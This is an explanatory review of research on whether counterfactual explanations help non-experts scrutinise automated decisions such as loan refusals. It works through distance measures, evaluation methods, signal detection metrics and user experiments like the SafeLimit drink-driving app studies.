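# Do counterfactual explanations help non-experts scrutinise AI decisions?

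## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what is it meant to do?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an AI system's input that would have changed the system's decision. For example, a bank whose software turns down a loan application might tell the applicant, "With £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan." This explains how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, but not how the software works internally.

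That omission is much of the appeal of counterfactual explanations. Lenders, employers and courts use machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past data. A large model may combine its inputs through millions of numerical settings. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the output of such models intelligible. Most people affected by these decisions have no training in machine learning. For them, an explanation succeeds if it lets them scrutinise a decision, that is, examine it well enough to tell a sound one from a wrong or unfair one.

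*Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) dates the technique to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as "adult". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) then popularised it as a kind of explanation to offer the public. Its first example is a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 a year but would have been accepted on £45,000.

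A counterfactual explanation describes how the decider decides, so it can be true even when the decider's reasons are bad. Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. It is true that the trust would go if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Likewise, the loan statement would be true even if income had no bearing on who repays.

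### The closest input with a different outcome

Mathematically, the explanation is the result of a search. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, write the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the list of facts the system received about a person, such as income, debt and address. The model $f$ is the rule that turns such a list into a decision, and $y'$ is the decision the person wanted. An altered list is $x'$, and $d(x, x')$ measures how far it is from the real one. The expression "arg min" stands for the $x'$ that makes this distance smallest. The formula picks the altered list closest to the real one from all those that would have produced the wanted decision.

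Wachter and colleagues include the condition in the quantity to minimise, $\lambda (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$. The first term penalises missing the wanted output $y'$, and the second penalises departing from the original facts $x$. The computer raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers run nearly the same calculation as the one used to find a counterfactual. They look for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it, and they tend to find changes that people barely notice. So a counterfactual can satisfy the formula and still be of no use to a person. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the formula defines closeness.

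### One refusal, three true answers

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income, subtracting four times their debt (both in thousands of pounds), and subtracting another 10 if they live in district D. It approves applicants who score at least 50. An applicant in D with an income of £35,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 70 − 20 − 10 = 40, so the lender refuses the loan.

Any one of three changes would have added the missing ten points. We can rank them by distance, which is the sum of the changes after dividing each by a figure that puts it on a common scale. A move out of D counts as 1.

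| Change | New score | Distance if income is divided by 10 and debt by 2 | Distance if both are divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises from £35,000 to £40,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debt falls from £5,000 to £2,500 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Applicant lives outside D | 50 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant hears about income under the first measure and about debt under the second. Both measures are defensible. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median value. This would give divisors of 10 and 2 if applicants typically sat £10,000 from the median income and £2,000 from the median debt. Dividing both changes by 10 gives a pound of debt the same weight as a pound of income.

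Both answers are true, but they don't reveal the district rule. A neighbour across the boundary with the same income and debt gets the loan, and "with £5,000 more income" gives the applicant no reason to suspect this.

The result also depends on how the distance combines the changes. Adding them up (the Manhattan distance) favours changing one feature, while squaring them first (as in the Euclidean distance) penalises a single large change more heavily, so the search spreads the change across features. With both features divided by 10, the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance for this applicant is £1,000 more income together with £2,000 less debt.

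Wachter and colleagues found that different distance measures gave different counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race. They searched for the change that would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28, the plain squared distance produced a grade average of 5.3, an LSAT score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. Their recommended measure kept the grade average at 3.3, raised the LSAT score to 33.5 and also changed the student's race to white. For another student, whose prediction was above average, the squared distance produced a grade average of minus 1.6.

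### Sparse, plausible, actionable

Researchers ask for more than closeness because a close counterfactual can still contain oddities like a negative grade average. Their list of desirable properties has grown to ten in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but three come up constantly.

A counterfactual is *sparse* if it changes few features. Sparsity is thought to help because people can follow one or two changes but lose track of six. A counterfactual is *plausible* if the altered values are realistic, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) takes to mean that they lie within the range of the observed data and are not outliers. It is *actionable* if it alters only features the person can feasibly change, which rules out age but may allow income and debt.

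These properties can conflict. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) took 20 standard datasets and paired real cases that had received different outcomes. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. Real people who get different decisions usually differ in many respects, so a sparse counterfactual will mostly describe somebody who does not exist. Keane and Smyth also said that nobody in explainable AI had specifically tested the psychological argument for sparsity.

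Requiring actionability may conflict with the requirement of "Success", according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), because a search limited to what a person can change may find nothing. More important for scrutiny, the actionability requirement removes evidence. In their 2021 review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues say that a desirable counterfactual should never change features such as gender or race. That is sensible when advising applicants, who cannot act on a suggestion to change these features. But Greene and colleagues argue that counterfactuals can expose discrimination precisely when they include improper features. In the loan example, if the search cannot change the district, it can never produce the one counterfactual that would have revealed the decision rule.

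### Three purposes

Wachter and colleagues had three uses in mind: to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or alter the next one.

They use "understanding" in a modest sense. The applicant learns some of the facts the decision depended on, but not how the model weighs them.

Contesting means challenging the decision as wrong, unfair or unlawful. If the bank has £35,000 on file and the applicant earns £41,000, a counterfactual about income points straight at the faulty entry. Without it, as Wachter and colleagues observe, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items of data. (Whether the law entitles anyone to such an explanation is a separate matter.)

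Wachter and colleagues claim much less for counterfactuals as a way to detect unfairness. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the model's treatment of that person depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In the law-school model, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race and those for white students did not, though the same network produced both. Wachter and colleagues add that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than any explanation of a single decision. Enthusiasts for the method tend to overlook this large concession.

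The later literature uses the term "recourse" for altering a decision, which means that the person obtains a different one by changing their own circumstances. For example, a loan applicant who expects a pay rise learns from the explanation whether it is worth applying again. The advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model and the other facts it uses stay the same. Someone who changes career to earn more may also change some of those facts.

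The three purposes call for different counterfactuals. The applicant who wants the loan next year needs the counterfactual about income or debt, whichever is easier to change, but would need the one about the district to complain of unequal treatment. A single closest counterfactual cannot serve both purposes, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different ones may often be more helpful.

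They also hoped that explanations would build trust and so make the public more willing to accept automated decisions. They supported all this with legal and philosophical arguments and with examples computed from two datasets, the law-school dataset and one on diabetes. They called the resulting information "easily digestible" but did not test it on lay readers.

### Why people might find the form natural

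Research in psychology and philosophy gives reasons to expect counterfactual explanations to be easy to digest. In an influential review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reported that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else they expected. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Contrasting the two makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, whereas a complete explanation would also need the eyes, the wings and the missing stinger. Miller argues that complete explanations put too great a burden on the listener, and that laypeople will find contrastive ones more intuitive.

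*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) recounts evidence that people spontaneously imagine alternatives to what happened, especially after bad or unexpected outcomes. A refused loan is one such outcome. One influential theory holds that these thoughts help people form intentions for next time. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew on research of this kind to argue that counterfactuals can make a system's decisions intelligible, but warned that some help comprehension more than others.

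The argument has two gaps. First, some philosophers reject its premise. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks traditional theories can handle the contrasts anyway. Second, a foil is not the same as a counterfactual. Miller uses "foil" for a different outcome and "counterfactual" for a different cause. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs for yes-or-no decisions, because "refused" has only one alternative.

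Miller also lists questions that compare two objects, such as why one has a property that the other lacks. Complaints about fairness often take this form. A counterfactual about income can answer "What would have got me the loan?" but not "Why did you refuse me when you accepted my neighbour?"

People's habit of inventing their own what-ifs also doesn't mean they will make good use of one computed by a machine. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* reports that this psychological evidence led to a common assumption in the field that counterfactual explanations are naturally easy and helpful, and that researchers often took this as a reason not to test them on users.

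### The alternatives

The main alternative to counterfactual explanations is feature importance, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players.

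Greene and colleagues distinguish feature importance, which explains a model's score, from a counterfactual, which explains the decision. In their hiring example, an applicant would have got an interview if the CV had included the programming language Python. SHAP ranks several features above Python for the same applicant, but changing those might not have changed the decision. The counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants the interview.

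A counterfactual may not be the more useful explanation for someone who wants to know if the treatment was fair. The lender's rule is a simple sum, so a feature-importance statement could list plus 70 for income, minus 20 for debt and minus 10 for living in D, which would reveal the district penalty. Most real models are not simple sums, and Wachter and colleagues warn that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even in simple cases. Still, the example shows that a counterfactual is not automatically better for scrutiny.

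A causal statement, such as "we refused the loan because your income was £35,000", is simpler. It identifies the same feature as the counterfactual about income but doesn't give an income that would have been enough. Another option is a similar example. Keane and Smyth imagine a bank telling an applicant that an earlier customer on the same salary was also refused a loan of that amount. This suggests that the bank is consistent but doesn't show what either customer could have done to get the loan.

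### Who receives the explanation

A non-expert here is a person without training in machine learning, who may have either of the two roles that *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes. Decision makers work alongside an AI system and can act as a buffer between its advice and more vulnerable people. Decision subjects are the people the system or its user makes decisions about.

The loan applicant is a decision subject, the person the decision is about. Applicants know their own circumstances, can recognise a wrong income figure, and may be able to pay off a debt. But they have little power over the outcome and seldom see how the system treated anyone else.

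A judge or doctor who decides with AI advice may be an expert in law or medicine but still a non-expert in this sense. Recourse is no use to a judge, who cannot change a defendant's past. The hope is instead that the explanation will improve reliance, meaning how far the judge follows the system's output. Yacoby and colleagues sketch how this might work when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge learns that the defendant would have been rated low risk without one earlier felony conviction, the judge might look into that conviction, find that it involved no violence, and lower their estimate of the risk. If small changes to the criminal record would raise the rating in one case and lower it in another, the judge might give the rating less weight.

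## How can one test whether an explanation helps someone scrutinise a decision?

An explanation might prompt a judge to re-examine an old conviction, or an applicant to notice a wrong income figure. Testing whether it does requires an experiment, and a badly designed one can make a useless explanation look good.

Most researchers describe their experiments in terms from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field judged explanations by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

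### Three levels of evaluation

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations on the intended users doing the real task. If researchers build a system to help doctors diagnose a disease, they should watch doctors diagnose patients with it. If a program gives students hints on their homework, they should check whether the students do better in a later exam. An explanation is good if its users succeed at the task, which for Doshi-Velez and Kim can include catching more errors or discriminating less. They also want researchers to compare the explanations with those one person would give another, which is a demanding standard.

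*Human-grounded evaluation* keeps the people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can do it, so samples are larger and cheaper. There are three examples:

- In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the system to give a different output.

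*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a formula instead of participants to score an explanation, usually for properties such as closeness and sparsity. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven such scores. One measures how far the altered case lies from its five nearest neighbours in the training data, and another checks whether a second, separately trained model also puts the altered case in the new class. Such scores take little effort to compute, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments on people had shown that the kind of model or property in question helps. Researchers often skipped those experiments, as Keane and Smyth pointed out for sparsity.

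Two of the three examples of human-grounded evaluation have right answers, so the common description of this level as asking people for their opinion is mistaken. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for instance, participants saw line graphs with a heatmap marking the points on which a simulated AI had based its classification. They predicted the AI's answer in 20 training trials with feedback and then in 20 test trials without it. Their score was the share of test predictions that matched the AI's answers, regardless of how much they liked the heatmaps.

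Liedeker and colleagues, by contrast, collected only opinions. Their 167 participants rated counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation in these ratings, so they look more like a general impression of quality than five separate judgements. Both experiments count as human-grounded, but only the first could have shown that people misunderstood the system.

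Forward simulation has its own weakness because it ignores whether the model was right. Doshi-Velez and Kim define success as matching the model's output "regardless of the true output". Someone who had worked out the lender's rule from the loan example could predict every refusal in district D and see nothing wrong with the penalty. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, make a similar objection in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. They argue that people who decide with AI advice need to know when the system is likely to err, which a simulation test doesn't measure. They suggest asking participants directly whether a given prediction is uncertain.

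*Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tests scrutiny by asking participants whether an image classifier has labelled a picture correctly, given an explanation of its answer. When half the answers are right, guessing scores about 50%. The task is simplified, and no real decision, such as whether someone gets a loan, depends on it.

### Who takes part, what they do, and what counts

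The three labels combine choices that an experimenter can make separately, such as who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that studies report participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis, based on evidence such as qualifications or years of experience. Most studies just ask participants to rate their own knowledge.

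Members of the public recruited for a study aren't necessarily non-experts. Liedeker and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. On a scale from 1 (no experience of machine learning) to 4 (extensive experience), these participants rated themselves 2.67 on average. Paid participants also often want to finish quickly, whereas someone who has just been refused a mortgage has a strong reason to read the explanation carefully. A simplified test may therefore underestimate how much an explanation helps, as well as overestimate it.

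The task is a separate choice, and the taxonomy is ambiguous about it because calling a task "simplified" doesn't show whether a study belongs to the top or middle level. Doshi-Velez and Kim count an experiment as application-grounded if domain experts do "a simpler or partial task". A study in which doctors read half a patient's file therefore belongs to the top level, while one in which lay people read the whole file belongs to the middle one.

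In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) call a measure objective if it records how well people perform and subjective if it records their trust, satisfaction or sense of having understood. For example, if a person with diabetes uses an app to estimate blood sugar, its explanations have worked objectively if the person's own estimates improve without the app. They worry that people could like an explanation but learn nothing from it, and so come to trust advice without good reason.

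Realistic participants and tasks don't remove this worry. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) is an application-grounded study of software that marks brief arousals in sleep recordings, with users who know how to mark them by hand. One of its outcomes is trust, which averaged 8.8 for the software with explanations, 7.3 for the software without them, and 8.4 for the users' own manual scoring. These ratings are still opinions, and whether the extra trust is desirable depends on how often the software is wrong.

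### The applicant is the user

Both types of application-grounded experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim list have domain experts as participants. Their example of homework hints suggests a better reading, in which the participants are the people the explanation should help, because the hints are meant for students, who are not experts. On that reading, explanations of loan refusals would be tested on loan applicants rather than loan officers.

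By the same reasoning, the real user of an explanation for a refusal is the refused applicant, who has to work out whether the refusal rests on a mistake or an unfair rule, and whether to do anything about it. A loan officer knows the bank's policy far better but can't tell that the income on file is two years out of date. In their review of the literature, Liao and colleagues include "impacted groups" among the users of explanations, and contesting a decision among the reasons for wanting one.

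Such a test is hard to run, mainly because the experimenter must know which refusals were wrong. Payslips can settle a dispute about income, but it is much harder to show that a bank misjudged someone's ability to repay, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To test whether people can spot unfairness, the experimenter has to set a standard in advance, for example that the applicant's district should not count, and participants may reject it. It would also be unethical to plant errors in real applications. Experimenters can instead ask lay people to imagine that a lender has refused them, but these participants have nothing at stake and lack the private knowledge that makes real applicants good at spotting errors.

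### Hits and false alarms

Even when the experimenter knows which decisions are wrong, counting how many of them people catch isn't enough, as an invented example shows. People see 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and accept or reject each. Rejecting a wrong decision is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm.

| | Wrong decisions rejected | Right decisions rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
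|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Explanation A | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Explanation B | 5 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 25% | 2.5% | 1.29 | 1.32 |

An experimenter who counts only the errors caught will prefer A. One who wants people to accept the system will prefer B, because people who see B accept 93 decisions, compared with 82 when they see no explanation. B also gives slightly higher overall accuracy, with 83 correct judgements against 82 for no explanation and 70 for A. But people who see B accept three quarters of the wrong decisions, and anyone who accepted all 100 decisions without reading them would judge 80 correctly.

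The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer. The theory supposes that every decision arouses some degree of suspicion. The suspicion aroused by right decisions varies along a bell curve, and that aroused by wrong decisions varies along a curve of the same shape, further up the scale. People reject whatever exceeds their threshold. The quantity d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

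$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. With no explanation, people reject half of the wrong decisions, so their threshold is at the centre of the curve for wrong decisions, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0. They reject 10% of the right decisions, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for right decisions. The distance between the two centres, d′, is therefore 1.28. If people rejected right and wrong decisions equally often, d′ would be 0.

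The other quantity, $c$, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

A higher $c$ means that people need more convincing before they reject a decision.

Explanation A moves the threshold from 0.64 to 0 and reduces d′ from 1.28 to 1.05. People reject more decisions, both right and wrong, and become somewhat worse at telling them apart. With no explanation, they could have caught the same 14 errors by lowering their threshold, and would have rejected about 18 right decisions instead of 24. Explanation B moves the threshold the other way and barely changes d′. People accept more right decisions and more wrong ones, much as they would if told to be less suspicious.

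*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with a result like B. People who saw a language model's reasoning trace judged more of its answers correct, whether or not they were. Only one condition led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more incorrect ones than when they saw the solution alone.

### Where the threshold ought to be

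A change in the threshold for accepting advice isn't always bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking as signal detection, finds that people do better to lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. The same leaning can hurt them when they are more accurate than the AI.

The costs of the two kinds of error matter as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to checking AI-assisted work and gives a formula for the best threshold. In terms of the loan example, people should reject a decision when their evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

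$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The $V$ terms are the values of accepting a right decision and of rejecting a wrong one. The $C$ terms are the costs of a false alarm (rejecting a right decision) and of a miss (accepting a wrong one). If the values and costs are all equal, $\beta^*$ is 80/20, or 4. People should then object only on strong evidence, because most decisions are right.

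Suppose instead that a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, and set the values to zero. Then $\beta^*$ falls to 0.8. The total cost is 6 × 5 + 24 = 54 with explanation A and 10 × 5 + 8 = 58 with no explanation. So A reduces the harm even though it makes people worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. But lowering the threshold with no explanation would reduce the total cost further, to 6 × 5 + 18 = 48. This is a good reason to include a group in the experiment that gets only a plain warning to be careful, since the explanation may otherwise get credit for a reduction in harm that a warning achieves better.

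### What d′ leaves uncertain

The claim that B leaves discrimination unchanged depends on assuming two identical bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on explanations in recommender systems, uses a measure called A′ that doesn't require this assumption. The three rows of the table score 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78 by the usual formula for A′, so B looks slightly harmful. An experimenter should report the hit and false-alarm rates themselves, so that readers can check how much a conclusion depends on the measure.

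Small numbers are a more practical problem. With 20 wrong decisions and 80 right ones, the standard error of one person's d′ is about a third of a point. That is larger than the difference between A and no explanation, so it takes many participants to establish a difference of that size. Somebody who catches every error has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual remedy, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains, is to add half a hit and divide by one more than the number of errors. Four hits out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

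Real applicants each judge only one decision, their own. An experimenter can still compare the share of wrongly refused applicants who object with the share of correctly refused applicants who do. But if some applicants complain readily and others hardly ever, these pooled rates will understate how well a typical applicant can tell a wrong refusal from a correct one.

### Signal detection in studies of oversight

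Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection to study how well people supervise AI. In their proposal, the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output, so detecting it is close to scrutiny as defined here.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) then used the theory in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with some words chosen to mislead. One group worked without help. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some of these also received an explanation with indications of the AI's uncertainty. A further group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

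Neither overall accuracy nor discrimination (d′) differed reliably between the groups, but the threshold for saying that a theme was present did. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that one was present, and the shift was largest for those who also received the explanation (0.34 below the unaided group, against 0.19 for a recommendation alone). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of the unaided group. Knowing more about the subject improved discrimination but did not reduce the shift.

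Reporting only accuracy would have missed all this. Still, Benk and Miller's experiment does not directly test scrutiny, because participants had to detect a theme in a puzzle rather than a mistake by the AI. A lower threshold here means being more ready to say that the theme is present, which is not quite the same as being more ready to accept bad advice. Benk and Miller also tested only one kind of explanation, and they list counterfactuals among the kinds still to be compared.

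### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study people working with AI advice more often use the term "appropriate reliance", which means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. The simplest measures are the numbers in the table under other names. Over-reliance is the share of wrong decisions that people accept, which is 50% with no explanation, 30% with A and 75% with B. Under-reliance is the share of right decisions that they reject.

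Over-reliance and under-reliance, like hits and false alarms, need to be reported together, because either figure means little alone. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Eight experiments recorded how often people agreed with the AI, but agreement can rise either because people follow good advice or because they follow all advice. Trust ratings can't replace these measures either, since people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

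There is a further difficulty. A judge who ends up agreeing with a correct system may have reached the same view alone. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments asked people to decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise. That allows two finer measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to correct advice}}{\text{switched to correct advice} + \text{kept own wrong answer}}$$

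$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept own correct answer}}{\text{kept own correct answer} + \text{switched to wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a judge's first opinion is right in 8 of the 20 cases that the system gets wrong, and the judge sticks to it in 6 of those 8. Relative self-reliance is then 6/8, or 75%. This comes close to measuring scrutiny, but it leaves out the other 12 cases, in which the judge and the system begin with the same mistake. If an explanation leads the judge to notice and correct one of these mistakes, the score doesn't change, although this is probably one of the best results an explanation can have.

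*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best result achievable by combining their own information with the AI's. If the person knows nothing that the system doesn't, there is little room for improvement, and it would be unfair to blame the explanation for a poor result.

All these measures suit a judge or doctor, who can follow or ignore an AI's advice. They fit an applicant badly, because the bank has already decided and the applicant receives no advice. Hits and false alarms are easier to apply to applicants, because researchers can test whether wrongly refused applicants object more often than correctly refused ones.

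### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms that suggested human involvement, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) had tested an explanation on people.

The true share is probably a good deal higher. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "test" or "evaluation". The list did not include "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would put the figure at 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. The two counts cover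 different sets of papers, but by either count, most research on explanations does not test them on the people who are supposed to understand them.

Many existing tests are weak. Suh and colleagues found that the tests in some papers consisted of little more than a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the method was explainable. In others, participants chose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers omitted the number of participants.

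A review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations found that 36 (31%) contained a user study of some kind and that 21% tested a particular counterfactual method on people. Warren and colleagues cite the 21% as the share with any user testing, which is too low. They also report that about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method. In the review, that figure is the share of methods that researchers had compared with another method in a user study (seven out of 100). It is sometimes cited as the share of papers with any user evaluation, which understates that share more than fourfold.

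In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, with an average of about 309 people per experiment. But these participants played the role of decision makers receiving AI advice, often on tasks unrelated to what they knew, and seven of the experiments simulated the AI. Studies include people affected by the decisions much less often. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covered 116 groups of participants, but only eight studies included people with personal experience of the condition or problem being studied, most of them patients.

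## Do counterfactual explanations help people predict what a system will do?

Someone who can predict a system's decisions has learned something about how it works, so researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps people make such predictions, a test called forward simulation. Counterfactual explanations help a little, though not in every experiment. In two studies that compared them with plain causal statements, people preferred the counterfactuals but did not become reliably better at predicting the system's decisions.

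### The drink-driving app

For their 2022 experiment, Warren and colleagues invented an app, SafeLimit, that uses a standard formula to calculate whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its inputs are how much the person drank, over how long, their weight, their gender, and whether their stomach was full. The 127 participants first went through 40 cases, guessing the app's answer in each and then seeing it. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answer in 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

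| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The percentages cover both sets of cases. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would give about 50% correct. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the control group was reliable, at about two more correct answers in 40. The control group also saw the right answer after each of its first 40 guesses, so the comparison isolates what a counterfactual adds to experience with the app.

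Even this small gain may come from more guessing rather than better prediction. Participants could answer "Don't know", which counted as wrong, so an explanation that only made people more willing to guess would raise their scores.

The groups' opinions differed much more than their accuracy. Each satisfaction or trust score is the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5. The counterfactual group scored almost six points higher on trust in the app than the causal group (0.88 standard deviations), but their accuracy differed by only about one case in 40. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanation disappoints because it repeats a number the reader can already see, whereas the counterfactual gives a new one.

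Neither group's ratings differed reliably from the control group's, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactuals raised trust or causal explanations lowered it. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals carry no greater risk of misplaced trust than a verdict alone. But SafeLimit was always right, so nobody in the experiment could have trusted it too much.

### Why yes-or-no facts are easier

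In the second set of cases, the experimenters asked people to consider one particular fact each time, such as the person's weight. People predicted best when that fact was gender, next best when it was whether the stomach was full, and worst when it was weight or drinking time. With practice, accuracy on gender and stomach fullness rose from the first set to the second, but accuracy on the three numerical facts stayed about the same.

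Warren and colleagues attribute this to the number of values each feature could have. Gender and stomach fullness each had two, while weight had 36 in the cases and drinking time had 60. The amount of alcohol had far fewer values than weight or drinking time, and accuracy on it was in between.

The loan example shows why a counterfactual about a number is hard to apply to another case. The lender told an applicant in district D with £5,000 of debt that an income of £40,000 would have been enough. A neighbour in D with no debts needs only £30,000, so anyone who applies the £40,000 figure to the neighbour will overestimate the income required. The effect of the district is much easier to apply to other cases, because living in D lowers every applicant's score by ten points.

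The kind of explanation people had read made no reliable difference to this pattern, so counterfactuals neither caused it nor removed it. Warren and colleagues still advise designers to prefer categorical features (those with a few distinct values) when changing either a categorical or a numerical feature would change the outcome. In lending, that advice may conflict with the demand for actionable counterfactuals, because the features applicants can act on, such as income and debt, are often numerical, while categorical features include gender and race.

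### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Psychologists used SafeLimit again in 2023, in four experiments with about 180 people each. They compared counterfactual with causal explanations, but had no control group that saw no explanations. The explanations were vaguer than in the earlier experiment. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, with no figure given. Participants rated how helpful 16 of these explanations were, then judged 16 new cases without explanations.

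Half of the participants saw the same cases relabelled as decisions by an app called ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. Units of alcohol became a pH value and a full or empty stomach became a technical rating, but the numbers and verdicts stayed the same.

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's verdicts equally well with either. The subject of the cases made much more difference, as people got 66% right when the cases were about alcohol and 56% when they were about chemicals. Since the underlying problem was the same, the ten-point gap must come mostly from what people already believed about drinking. That gap is more than double the gain that Warren and colleagues found from counterfactuals.

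In a familiar subject, forward simulation can be a poor measure of what an explanation teaches, because much of a person's score may come from common sense that happens to agree with the system.

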